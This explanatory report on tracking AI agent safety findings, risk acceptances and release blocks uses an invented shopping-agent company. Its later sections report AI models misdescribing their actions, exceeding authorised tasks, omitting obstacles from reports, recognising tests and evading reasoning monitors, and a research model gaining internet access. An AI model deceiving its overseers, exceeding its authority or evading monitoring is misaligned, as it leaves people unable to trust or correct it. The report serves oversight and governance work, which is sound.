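Even when every finding is closed, the mean is a poor guide to whether a team is getting faster, because a few very long cases can dominate it. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report by Davidovič from Google's reliability engineers, tested mean time to recovery, the average time to end an outage. He simulated an improvement that always shortened outages and checked whether the mean fell. *What are MTTx metrics good for*, a post by the software vendor Blameless, reports that the mean failed to show the improvement in 38% of Davidovič's simulations for one company, 40% for a second and 20% for a third.

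Those three companies had 173, 103 and 609 outages in 2019 alone, according to slides by Nash (2022), and the mean was misleading least often at the company with the most. Pellwick might close only ten findings a year. If it became 20% faster at fixing every finding, and fix times varied as widely as an exponential distribution implies (many short ones and a few very long ones), the second year's mean would still be higher than the first year's about 31% of the time.

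Remediation times for findings pose the same statistical problem as recovery times for outages. De Vesine and Luck, two engineers at the software company Datadog, said in a 2025 conference talk that mean recovery times and raw incident counts produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives". The Kaplan–Meier median corrects the bias from open findings, but ten findings are still too few to show a reliable trend, so the directors should see the dates for each one.

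### Deadlines and what they encourage

Many companies set a deadline for each severity rank. Here is an invented set of deadlines for Pellwick, which counts time from confirmation and has separate limits for mitigation and remediation.

| Severity | Mitigate within | Fix and pass a retest within |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 days | 30 days |
| High | 7 days | 60 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 120 days |
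| Low | No deadline | Next major release |

F-31 took 42 days to remediate, 12 days past its deadline. F-32 is rated High, and Pellwick planned its fix for January 29, 2027, which is day 107.

Government deadlines depend on more than a single severity rank. CISA's directive of June 10, 2026 gives federal agencies between 3 and 60 days for most urgent flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadline depends on whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. It can change if the agency takes the system off the internet. FedRAMP (2026) made its own new rules mandatory from December 7, 2026 to match the directive. Those rules set deadlines from 12 hours to 192 days, which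 a provider can meet by reducing the flaw's impact rating without removing the flaw.

Any deadline gives people a reason to lower a finding's rank. F-31 scored 3 for reach, which brought its total to 9 and made it Critical. If somebody had argued that only some shops use order lookup and lowered that score to 2, the finding would have been High, with a deadline of 60 days instead of 30, and the 42-day fix would have been on time. FedRAMP has providers report earlier impact ratings next to the current one, along with the time of each reduction. It also warns them that recklessly or deliberately classifying flaws as unlikely to be exploited will count against their certification. Pellwick could keep a similar history and have someone outside the tools team check every rank that drops shortly before a deadline.

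Closing findings early is harder to spot. An engineer under pressure might close F-32 after ten clean attempts, which are too few to rule out even a 20% leak rate. If the leak returns, she could open a new finding with a new start date. When the original fix never worked, Pellwick should reopen the old finding with its original start date. F-46 was correctly treated as a new finding because the fix for F-32 worked until the model changed.

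The percentage of findings fixed on time can mislead too. Suppose all ten invented findings had a 30-day deadline. All five closed findings met it, so a report that counts only closed findings would show 100%. Four of the open findings are already late, and the fifth, which is 15 days old, isn't due yet. Counting every finding that is closed or overdue gives five out of nine, or 56%. The percentage also gives no incentive to fix a late finding, because one day late counts the same as 200 days late.

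Differences of this kind may partly explain a survey result in the Cyentia Institute's 2026 report, where 57% of top executives but only 15% of security practitioners said their organisation consistently met its deadlines. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* reports that the median organisation takes 39 days to resolve high-risk findings, while targets are often 7 days. The executives and practitioners may have worked at different companies, so the survey doesn't prove that anyone hid bad news.

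A deadline may also be impossible to meet. The Verizon report, as quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, concludes that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". If Pellwick's tools team needs two weeks to change and test a tool, a seven-day deadline for such fixes will mostly lead people to rank findings lower or close them hastily. Pellwick should base its deadlines on its own past fix times and shorten them when it hires people or improves its tests. It should also have someone outside the team retest a few closed findings every quarter.

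## Risk acceptances and release blocks

Pellwick can't always fix a finding by its deadline, and it may have a good reason to ship a release with a known problem. A *risk acceptance* is a dated, signed decision by an authorised person to leave a finding unfixed for a stated period. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether the company chose to leave a problem unfixed or forgot about it. Acceptances also need their own measures, because excluding accepted findings from the data can make reported fix times shorter even if the company fixes nothing.

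### Acceptance, delay and silence

People often call a finding "accepted" when something else has happened to it. All the examples in this table are invented.

| What happened | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | The chief executive signs that F-32, the gift problem, may stay in release 4.3 until February 5, 2027 | Open, accepted |
| Postponement | The instructions team moves its fix for F-32 from December to January | Open, and overdue once the deadline passes |
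| False alarm | M. Sorley sees that a flagged reply contained only the tester's own address | Not a finding |
| Partial mitigation | A filter blocks most replies that contain an address | Open, with less risk |
| Silence | The deadline passes and nobody writes anything down | Open, overdue |

A team's decision to postpone its own work doesn't mean anyone with authority has judged the risk tolerable in the meantime. F-32's deadline was December 13, 2026, but the fix was planned for January 29, so someone senior had to accept the risk for the 47 days in between.

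F-31, the missing check in the order-lookup tool, is an example of silence. Everyone involved knew about the problem, but during the 12 days it was overdue, Pellwick neither switched off order lookup nor asked its board to accept the risk.

Calling a real finding a false alarm is tempting because, unlike accepting the risk, it doesn't require a senior signature. An auditor who samples the risk acceptances should therefore also sample the findings marked as false alarms.

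FedRAMP's traditional process treated three kinds of request separately. A provider could claim that a flaw was a false positive, argue for a lower rating because of other protections, or ask to leave the flaw open because a fix would break the service. The last request comes closest to a risk acceptance, and FedRAMP would not approve it for a high-risk flaw until the provider had reduced the risk. Under FedRAMP's newer rules, a provider that won't fully mitigate or remediate a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it must list the flaw as accepted and explain why. This keeps old flaws visible, but a flaw can be listed as accepted without anyone having decided that the risk is tolerable.

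ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, requires a company to set its own criteria for accepting risks. The *risk owner*, the person accountable for a risk, must approve the plan for treating it and accept whatever risk remains. A certified company could therefore have accepted a great deal of risk, as long as its own criteria allowed it.

### A valid acceptance

Here is Pellwick's invented acceptance for F-32.

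| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-32: agent gives gift recipients the buyer's address. 2 leaks in 400 attempts on release 4.3 (run EV-151) |
| Severity | High |
| Reason | Release 4.3 fixes F-31, which is Critical. Waiting for the gift fix would keep shops on release 4.1 until January 29 |
| Safeguards meanwhile | Shops can switch off gift tracking. H. Brandt tells every shop by December 7. M. Sorley searches the live gift chats for leaked addresses every Monday |
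| Who fixes it | Instructions team, in release 4.4 |
| Who accepts the risk | J. Whitcombe, chief executive, November 20, 2026 |
| Ends | February 5, 2027 |
| Review earlier if | A live chat leaks an address, the rented model changes, or the fix slips |

Pellwick shipped release 4.3 because holding it back would have left shops with the worse flaw for another 67 days. A reader can check that reason against other records, which she couldn't do with "low priority" or "business need".

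The safeguards are weaker than they look. Switching off gift tracking protects shoppers only at the shops that do it. If 20 of Pellwick's 50 shops switch it off, shoppers at the other 30 are still exposed. M. Sorley's Monday search finds leaks after they have happened, so it can trigger a review but doesn't protect the first buyer affected.

The acceptance ends a week after the planned fix, which leaves time for a retest on the live service. An acceptance that runs "until fixed" has no end date, so nobody has to review it. The review conditions cover changes that nobody can predict when setting the end date. For example, a new version of the rented model would make the result of 2 in 400 out of date.

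Pellwick's rule for who may sign depends on severity.

| Severity | Who may accept | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Leader of the team that owns the finding | 12 months |
| Medium | Head of security | 6 months |
| High | Chief executive | 90 days |
| Critical | Board | 14 days |

L. Amsel, the product director, isn't on the list because she is responsible for release dates. A rule that nobody may ever accept a Critical finding would sound stricter than the last row, but staff would have nobody to ask when a fix runs late, as it did for F-31, and could be more likely to keep quiet about it.

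Even the chief executive is accepting a risk that falls mainly on other people, such as a buyer whose former partner learns her new address. She never agreed to that risk. Pellwick can't ask every shopper for consent, but it can tell the shops about the risk. They at least know who their customers are and can switch the feature off.

### Criteria set before the result

In the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, "acceptance" refers to a decision about a whole model rather than a single finding. The developer writes "systemic risk acceptance criteria" into its safety framework and uses them to decide whether the model may go ahead.

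Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. They also outline the safeguards they would need at each tier. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If not, they hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

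METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, has a tier for hacking. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time on exercises that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer has to verify the identity of anyone who wants its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train and filter the model against harmful replies. METR notes that its example safeguards may not be enough for their tiers, so a release criterion can be measurable and still be too lenient.

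The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for the chance that the model improves after the test, that the test failed to bring out everything the model can do, and that people get around the safeguards. Pellwick's limit of 4 leaks in 400 has no margin. A release with exactly 4 leaks passes, but the 95% interval for its true leak rate goes up to about 2.5%. If Pellwick wants reasonable confidence that the rate is below 2%, it has to lower the limit to 2 leaks, where the interval goes up to about 1.8%. Release 4.3 would have narrowly passed under that limit.

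The Code's deadlines don't guarantee that the criteria come before the results. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the European Commission of it. A developer could conceivably see a test score and then confirm a framework under which that score is acceptable. Later changes are easier to trace because each update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why, and the EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

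When H. Brandt set Pellwick's limit in September, he didn't know which release it would stop. By November, when J. Whitcombe accepted F-32, everybody knew what a delay would cost, so there was more pressure to accept. But she also knew more than anyone had in September, including that the leaks affected only gift orders and that shops could switch the feature off. Pellwick needs both limits set in advance and decisions on individual findings, because release 4.3 met the limit with 2 leaks and still contained a High finding that somebody had to accept.

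Accepting findings one at a time can also let the total risk grow unnoticed. Suppose five accepted findings each cause the agent to leak an address in about one chat in 10,000. If the agent handles 200,000 chats a month, each finding causes about 20 leaks, and together they cause about 100. Five people might each have considered 20 tolerable. Signatories to the Code have to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each systemic risk separately, and Pellwick's board should likewise read all the open acceptances together a few times a year.

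Under Measure 7.2, signatories also send the AI Office a report in which they justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. Most of Pellwick's acceptance form follows the same pattern. The measure doesn't require an end date, but a small company probably needs one more than a large developer does, because nobody else will remind it to review the decision.

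### Counting acceptances

The directors should see four measures:

- *open acceptances by severity*: how many are in force on the reporting date, at each rank
- *age*: the days since somebody first accepted the finding, including all renewals
- *past expiry*: how many have reached their end date without a fix or a renewal
- *renewed*: how many have been extended, and how often

These measures matter because accepting findings can distort the other measures. In the invented example from the discussion of remediation times, five of the ten findings are closed and five are still open. Suppose Pellwick has accepted the two oldest open findings, at 90 and 120 days, and removes them from its data.

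| Measure | All ten findings | Without the two accepted ones |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings | 5 | 3 |
| Median time to remediate | 30 days | 20 days |
| Age of the oldest open finding | 120 days | 60 days |
| Fixed within 30 days, out of those closed or overdue | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

Every figure improves although nobody has fixed anything. The median is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. With eight findings left, the estimated share still open falls to 87.5% on day 5, 75% on day 8, 62.5% on day 12 and 46.9% on day 20, so the median is 20 days, ten fewer than before.

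The clock on an accepted finding should keep running until a retest shows the fix. Stopping it on the day of acceptance is no better than removing the finding from the data if the acceptance comes early. If Pellwick had accepted both findings on day 3, they would have left the calculation before the first fix on day 5, and the median would again be 20 days.

The five open findings could look like this in a register, with the same 30-day deadline for all of them.

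| Age of finding | Severity | Accepted | Acceptance ends | Renewals | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | High | Day 30 | Day 150 | 1, on day 90 | Accepted |
| 90 days | Medium | Day 30 | Day 75 | 0 | Acceptance expired 15 days ago |
| 60 days | Medium | No | – | – | Overdue by 30 days, no decision |
| 40 days | Low | No | – | – | Overdue by 10 days, no decision |
| 15 days | High | No | – | – | Not due yet |

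Pellwick has one open acceptance, one past expiry and one renewal. The open one is 90 days old. Counting from the latest renewal would make it 30 days old, and a finding whose acceptance was renewed every month would never look older than a month.

The number of open risk acceptances belongs next to the number of overdue findings without one, because a company with few acceptances may be leaving overdue findings undecided. If the directors see only that there is one open acceptance, for example, they could miss two overdue findings that nobody has decided about. People can also make the register look better by putting six findings into one acceptance, or by setting end dates five years ahead so that no acceptance expires soon.

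Some renewals are reasonable, for example when a supplier has promised a fix and is late. But the person who signed the original acceptance would have to admit a mistake to refuse a renewal, so Pellwick could have someone more senior sign the second one. For a High finding, that would be the board.

### Release blocks and overrides

A *release block* is a decision to stop a version from shipping because it failed a criterion set beforehand, as release 4.2 did in October. An *override* is a decision to ship a version even though it failed a release criterion.

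If L. Amsel had let release 4.2 go out on October 19 to keep a promise to a large shop, she would have exposed shoppers to F-31 and F-32. Leaving known findings unfixed is a risk acceptance, so her decision would have needed a reason, safeguards, an end date and a signature from someone with authority. Because F-31 is Critical, only the board could have signed.

An override can also cover more than the findings it lists, because the limit applies to all leaks, including unexplained ones. If M. Sorley had traced only nine of the twelve leaks by October 19, accepting F-31 alone would have left out the other three. An override should therefore name the failed criterion as well as the findings. Pellwick should enter it in both lists under one number so that the directors don't mistake it for two decisions.

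Companies can also override a criterion without calling it an override. After seeing 12 leaks, somebody could raise the limit from 4 to 12, exclude eight of the leaking test cases as "unrealistic", or call the release a pilot and send it to ten shops. In each case, real shoppers would use a release that failed the original criterion, and the report would show no overrides. Pellwick should count any such change between a failed run and the release as an override, unless it corrects a demonstrated error, such as a false alarm.

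A release block applies only to versions that haven't shipped. Shops were already using release 4.4 when Pellwick found 12 leaks in it, so only a rule for withdrawing a live release could have helped. Measure 4.2 of the EU Code covers this case for models by including withdrawal and recall.

### What a year without blocks can mean

Pellwick can report blocks as a share of the releases it tested. Two of its four invented releases, 4.2 and 4.5, exceeded the limit and were blocked, and a director might prefer to see no blocks.

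Zero blocks in four releases could mean that the agent is safe, or it could be luck. If the agent's true leak rate were 0.5%, each release would have about a 95% chance of staying within 4 leaks in 400, and all four would pass about 81% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, exactly on the limit, all four would still pass about 16% of the time.

It could also mean that the tests are weak, as they were for release 4.4's new features, or that the criteria are loose. With a limit of 40 in 400, even release 4.2 would have passed easily.

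Pellwick can find out which explanation fits by removing the check from the order-lookup tool in a copy of the current release and running the usual attempts. If that copy passes, the tests or the limit need work. The scores also help, because four releases with 0, 1, 0 and 0 leaks are more reassuring than four with 4, 3, 4 and 4, although neither year had a block. Pellwick should also compare the passes with what happened after release. If shops keep reporting leaks from releases that passed, the tests are missing something.

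A high number of blocks isn't necessarily bad news either, because a team may submit unfinished versions to get early feedback, and each one counts as blocked. Pellwick can label those runs "development" beforehand, as it does with other trial runs, and count only versions that somebody proposed to ship.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did in internal tests, sometimes by inaccurately describing what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

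Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect, in that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps going will finish more tasks, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining it.

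This was a release block in the strict sense only if "the bar" was a limit that OpenAI had written down before the tests. If its managers instead looked at the results and decided they were too poor, their judgement may have been good, but it is harder to audit. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous one on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not say which.

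A release rule could require that a new model be no worse than the last. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6.1's predecessor, describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, so GPT-6.1 would have broken the rule by doing so even once. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two tests rank the same models in opposite order, so a company that chooses its own release test partly determines whether a new model passes.

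In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) of the AI newsletter Transformer credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection would hold even if OpenAI had a written limit, because the company could change it.

Seven weeks later OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new model for the hardest projects. OpenAI's report on the safety tests, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on November 17. According to the main results, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles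 when it reported on its work.

Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better at it than GPT-6.1, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misreporting an action. But if OpenAI's bar was "no worse than the predecessor" on every test, releasing GPT-6.2 overrode that bar. If the bar allowed a small decline in one area, GPT-6.2 passed with a known weakness that somebody at OpenAI accepted. OpenAI did disclose the weakness, which is more than many suppliers would do. A customer would also want to know who accepted it, which safeguards apply, and when OpenAI will review it.

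Thezvi is sceptical of the similar scores as well. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse in use, so the same score is weaker evidence for the newer model than for the older one. A fixed release criterion can therefore become easier to pass.

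OpenAI lifted a different kind of block that autumn. It had paused training of its most capable models after a research model got limited internet access on September 20. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Pellwick should write down who may lift a block and what they need to see first. The decision was simple for release 4.2 because release 4.3 replaced it and passed the same 400 attempts.

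### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company decides which safeguards its models need. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

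The argument has some force, since a pause at Anthropic doesn't stop anyone else's model. But the decision now depends partly on how close Anthropic's rivals are. The same test result could lead Anthropic to pause when it is far ahead and to continue when a rival is close, even though the model would be equally dangerous. A company also has the strongest reason to talk itself out of a pause when it faces competition, and a promise made beforehand is meant to help it resist.

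A change like this doesn't appear in a count of blocks or overrides. If Pellwick suspended its limit whenever a competitor was about to launch, a release with 12 leaks could ship without an override, because no limit would apply. Pellwick's directors should therefore see every change to the release criteria, with its date and reason, next to the number of blocks. Anthropic did at least make its change in a published, versioned document that outsiders could read and criticise. That was better than quietly ignoring a strict rule, even though leaving the rule unchanged would have made a better impression.

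Measure 4.2 of the EU Code has no exception for a signatory whose competitors are ahead. But signatories write their own acceptance criteria, so how much the measure constrains them depends heavily on how closely the AI Office examines their reasons for those criteria.

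## Putting the measures into a management report

Pellwick's directors meet once a quarter and may spend twenty minutes on the agent's safety. They won't read much more than a page beforehand. The invented report below, dated April 5, 2027, compares the last two quarters. The leak figures come from Pellwick's leak tests, but the findings also include problems from its other tests, such as attempts to get refunds that a shopper isn't owed.

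### One page, two quarters

| Line | Oct–Dec 2026 | Jan–Mar 2027 | Uncertainty | Decision it informs | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in each release tested | 4.2: 12 of 400; 4.3: 2 of 400 | 4.4: 0 of 400 | True rates of 1.7–5.2%, 0.1–1.8% and 0–1.0% | Ship, hold back or withdraw a release | H. Brandt, head of security |
| Tools that no leak test covers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | Exact, but a covered tool may still be poorly tested | Which tests to write next | R. Tolley, tester |
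| New findings: Critical, High, Medium, Low | 1, 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | Two people may rank a finding differently | Which fixes get staff first | M. Sorley, who reviews failures |
| Recurrences | 0 of 7 new findings | 1 of 8 (F-43, same cause as F-33) | Depends on the cause codes | Whether to fix a cause in every tool at once | P. Hallam, head of engineering |
| Days to remediate, Critical and High | F-31 (Critical): 42 | F-32 (High): 107 | Single cases | Whether to move engineers to these fixes | P. Hallam |
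| Median days to remediate, Medium and Low | Medium: 35 (3 findings); Low: 21 (2) | Medium: 35 (6 findings); Low: 19 (6) | Too few findings for a trend | Whether the deadlines are realistic | P. Hallam |
| Open findings at the end of the quarter | 3, the oldest 78 days | 5, the oldest 135 days | Too low if anyone closed a finding early | Which old findings the directors should discuss | P. Hallam |
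| Overdue without a decision, at any time in the quarter | 1 of 7 findings (F-31, 12 days) | 0 of 11 | Depends on the severity ranks, which set the deadlines | Whether staff report late fixes soon enough | H. Brandt |
| Risk acceptances in force | 1 of 3 open findings | 3 of 5; none expired or renewed | The count doesn't show the combined risk | Fix, restrict or keep accepting | J. Whitcombe, chief executive |
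| Releases that failed the limit | 1 of 2: 1 blocked, 0 overridden | 0 of 1 | One pass is weak evidence | Whether the limit is still right | L. Amsel, product director |
| Changes to limits or test cases | 0 | 0 | Exact, if the log is complete | Whether the quarters are comparable | H. Brandt |

The medians include open findings and cover everything that Pellwick has confirmed since October 1, 2026.

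Each line in the report has to have one person who explains it at the meeting, even if several people did the work. Pellwick should drop a line if nobody can name a decision it might change.

The line on overdue findings covers the whole quarter because a count on December 31 would have missed F-31, which Pellwick had fixed by then.

### What to leave out

Directors may ask for a single safety score. If Pellwick averaged the percentage of attempts that the agent resisted and the percentage of releases that it didn't have to block, the score would rise from 74 to 100 between the two quarters. L. Amsel's decision to block release 4.2 was probably the best anyone at Pellwick made that autumn, but it would have lowered that quarter's score from 99 to 74.

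A median across all severities would also mislead, by overstating how much faster the engineers had become. It would have fallen by a third, from 42 days to 28, mainly because half of the new findings were Low, and those are quick to fix. Medium findings took 35 days in both quarters, and Low findings went from 21 days to 19.

Activity counts, such as transcripts read or training sessions held, can go in an appendix because they tend to rise whether or not the agent gets safer.

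### Reading the lines together

Leaks fell from 14 to 0 in the January–March column, but Pellwick made only 400 attempts that quarter, compared with 800 in the earlier one. Even the fairer comparison, 2 leaks on release 4.3 against none on release 4.4, could easily be luck. If both releases leaked equally often, two leaks would both fall on release 4.3 about a quarter of the time.

The second line is more worrying because it shows that no leak test covered the invoice tool or the chat search in release 4.4. New attempts later in April produced 12 leaks on that release. The first line alone would have reassured a director on April 5, but with the second, the director could have asked R. Tolley when the tests for those two tools would be ready.

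Management needs to read remediation times alongside the acceptances. By March 31, H. Brandt had accepted two Medium findings, which were 113 and 135 days old. If P. Hallam had left them out, the Medium median would have been 26 days instead of 35. Acceptances rose from one to three over the same period, so a director should ask whether the median still includes the accepted findings.

The report should list blocks next to overrides because their sum is the number of releases that failed the limit. If L. Amsel had shipped release 4.2 in October, the report would have shown one override and no blocks, with the same 12 leaks. Zero for both means that every release passed, as long as nobody loosened the limit or removed difficult test cases. The last line of the report is there to confirm that nobody did.

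Directors can also check some of the arithmetic themselves. Pellwick had 3 open findings on December 31, confirmed 8 more, and had 5 open on March 31, so it must have closed 6. P. Hallam should be able to name all six and the retest each one passed. If she can name only five, somebody may have merged two findings or relabelled one as a false alarm.

### When a measure becomes a target

These comparisons matter more once somebody's pay depends on a line in the report. Suppose the board promises L. Amsel a bonus if every release leaks in fewer than 1% of attempts. She could earn it by pushing for a safer agent, but she could also ask for gentler attempts, postpone the tests of a new tool, or have engineers block the 400 known attacks by their exact wording. The last three lower the leak rate without protecting shoppers, so the board can't tell from the rate whether the agent has improved.

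The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in monetary policy in 1975, and it is now named after him. AI developers also have to watch for it in training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model has a section on "Goodharting" in its review of the training process.

A target can also do harm when everyone is honest. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It says the extra time produced better evaluations because its teams had improved their methods for bringing out what the model could do. A manager judged only on punctuality might have delivered weaker tests on time. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, which a sceptic could call relaxing the standard after missing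 it. Outsiders can debate that decision because the company published both the delay and the change.

Pellwick would do better to keep its targets and make them harder to meet dishonestly than to drop them. One of those targets, the limit of 4 leaks in 400, kept release 4.2 from reaching shoppers.

Pairing two measures helps if cheating on one makes the other look worse. For example, a team can shorten its fix times by accepting hard findings instead of fixing them, but this raises the number of acceptances. The pair fails if the team can keep hard findings out of both measures, such as by calling them false alarms, so Pellwick has to count false alarms too.

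Sampling by internal audit can catch what the pairs miss, although small samples work poorly at a small company. Pellwick has closed ten findings since October. If staff closed two of them too early, a random sample of three would include at least one of those only 53% of the time, so the auditor should check all ten.

The testers also shouldn't report to the person who wants the release out. R. Tolley works for H. Brandt, and L. Amsel can't edit the test cases or the limit. But testers who work apart from the product team may hear about new tools late, which may be how two tools in release 4.4 went untested.

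Companies can separate authors from reviewers in the same way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judges that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published it with separate reviews by two other people inside the company and by METR.

Outside reviewers may find it easier to disagree. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a later claim that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. The risk may still be very low, but the published argument did not convince a reviewer who had also seen non-public material.

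### Tracing a number back to a transcript

An auditor tests the report by picking one number and tracing it back to its source. In this example, she picks the 42 days for F-31.

1. She asks for the query behind the line and for the copy of the findings list that Pellwick saved on December 31. The query returns one closed Critical finding, F-31.
2. The list gives October 14 as the date of confirmation and November 25 as the closing date, 42 days apart. It also cites run EV-142 and the retest, run EV-153.
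3. She opens the record of EV-142, checks its hash against the timestamped chain, and finds nine failures under F-31. M. Sorley read them on October 14.
4. She reads one of the nine transcripts. The tester gives an order number that isn't his, the tool returns a stranger's order, and the reply contains the planted address.
5. She opens EV-153 and confirms that the same nine attacks failed on the live service on November 25.

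After tracing a number down to check that it has a basis, she works in the opposite direction. She picks a failed transcript at random from the year's runs and follows it up to the report, which can reveal a failure the directors were never told about.

The link between the evaluation records and the reported figures often breaks in the management report. If somebody types the figures into a slide by hand, 42 can become 24. The figures on a live dashboard can change after the directors have seen them. If Pellwick merges two of the autumn's findings in February, an auditor who reruns December's query in April will get six new findings where the directors saw seven. She needs the saved copy of December's results to explain the difference.

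The report should also record any corrections made to it. Anthropic added a changelog to its *Alignment Risk Update* three days after the report's date, so anyone who had relied on the first version could see what had changed. In one entry, Anthropic clarified that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system, by attacking it.

The trail can also break if the original log is incomplete. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes such a case. Outside researchers found that attackers could use its Copilot assistant to open files without leaving a record in Microsoft 365's central audit log. A separate logging platform had recorded the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million security logs. It found no evidence of harm to customers and repaired the audit log. Pellwick's order database would be a similar backup.

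### What directors, regulators and customers should receive

Pellwick can use the same records for all three readers, but they need different parts.

| | Directors | Regulator | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | All, including blocked ones | Those the law covers | The one she would get and any she already uses |
| Open findings | All, with owners | Those that bear on the legal duty, with evidence on request | Those that affect her release |
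| Risk acceptances | All, with the signatory | The reason and the evidence | The risk, the end date and what she can switch off |
| Exact attacks | Not needed | On request, in confidence | After the fix |

Any figure that appears in more than one of these documents should have the same denominator and date in each. Otherwise the directors may read "12 leaks in 400" while a customer reads "97% success rate".

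From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to send the state's Department of Financial Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summary is due every three months unless the department agrees to another reasonable schedule, according to Davis Polk. Internal use means use within the company, whether or not the model is on sale.

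This fills a gap in public reporting, because the act requires a public transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that appears to be more powerful than its Mythos and that the company doesn't plan to release. The act wouldn't require a transparency report on a model that stays inside the company, but the quarterly summary would have to include any assessment of catastrophic risk from using it there.

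The bill text from the New York State Senate requires the office that receives the summaries to limit who can read them, though it may share them with other government bodies. The bill also exempts them from public-records requests, but the exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, while the duty to submit summaries every three months is in section 1422. This is probably a drafting error, but it could give someone grounds to demand the summaries.

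Confidentiality lets a developer be frank about weaknesses that an attacker could use. It also prevents outsiders from comparing what the developer tells the state with what it tells them. The act doesn't prescribe counts or denominators for the summaries, so a developer might send little more than "we consider the risk low" every quarter. The office could ask for the same figures each time, such as the number of incidents in internal use and the number of runs the developer searched to find them.

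Pellwick has no such duty. The act's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, and a leaked address is far below that.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic publish

In its report, Microsoft says it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, along with more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that affect access to healthcare. The report's description of these reviews doesn't state how many releases they delayed or stopped, so readers can't tell from the counts how strict the reviews were.

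In 2025 Microsoft's security team received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft breaks the cases down by type of impact but not by severity, although it has a severity scale. It also leaves out how long the fixes took and how many of the problems had occurred before.

The percentages here also depend on which cases are counted. Information disclosure, the category closest to Pellwick's leaks, makes up 21.3% of all cases, but about 35% after excluding the 39.9% that were not vulnerabilities, were not safety harms, or could not be reproduced. Microsoft's leaders may see more detail than the public does, since they hold quarterly oversight meetings with its Responsible AI Council and the company has internal tools for tracking risk trends.

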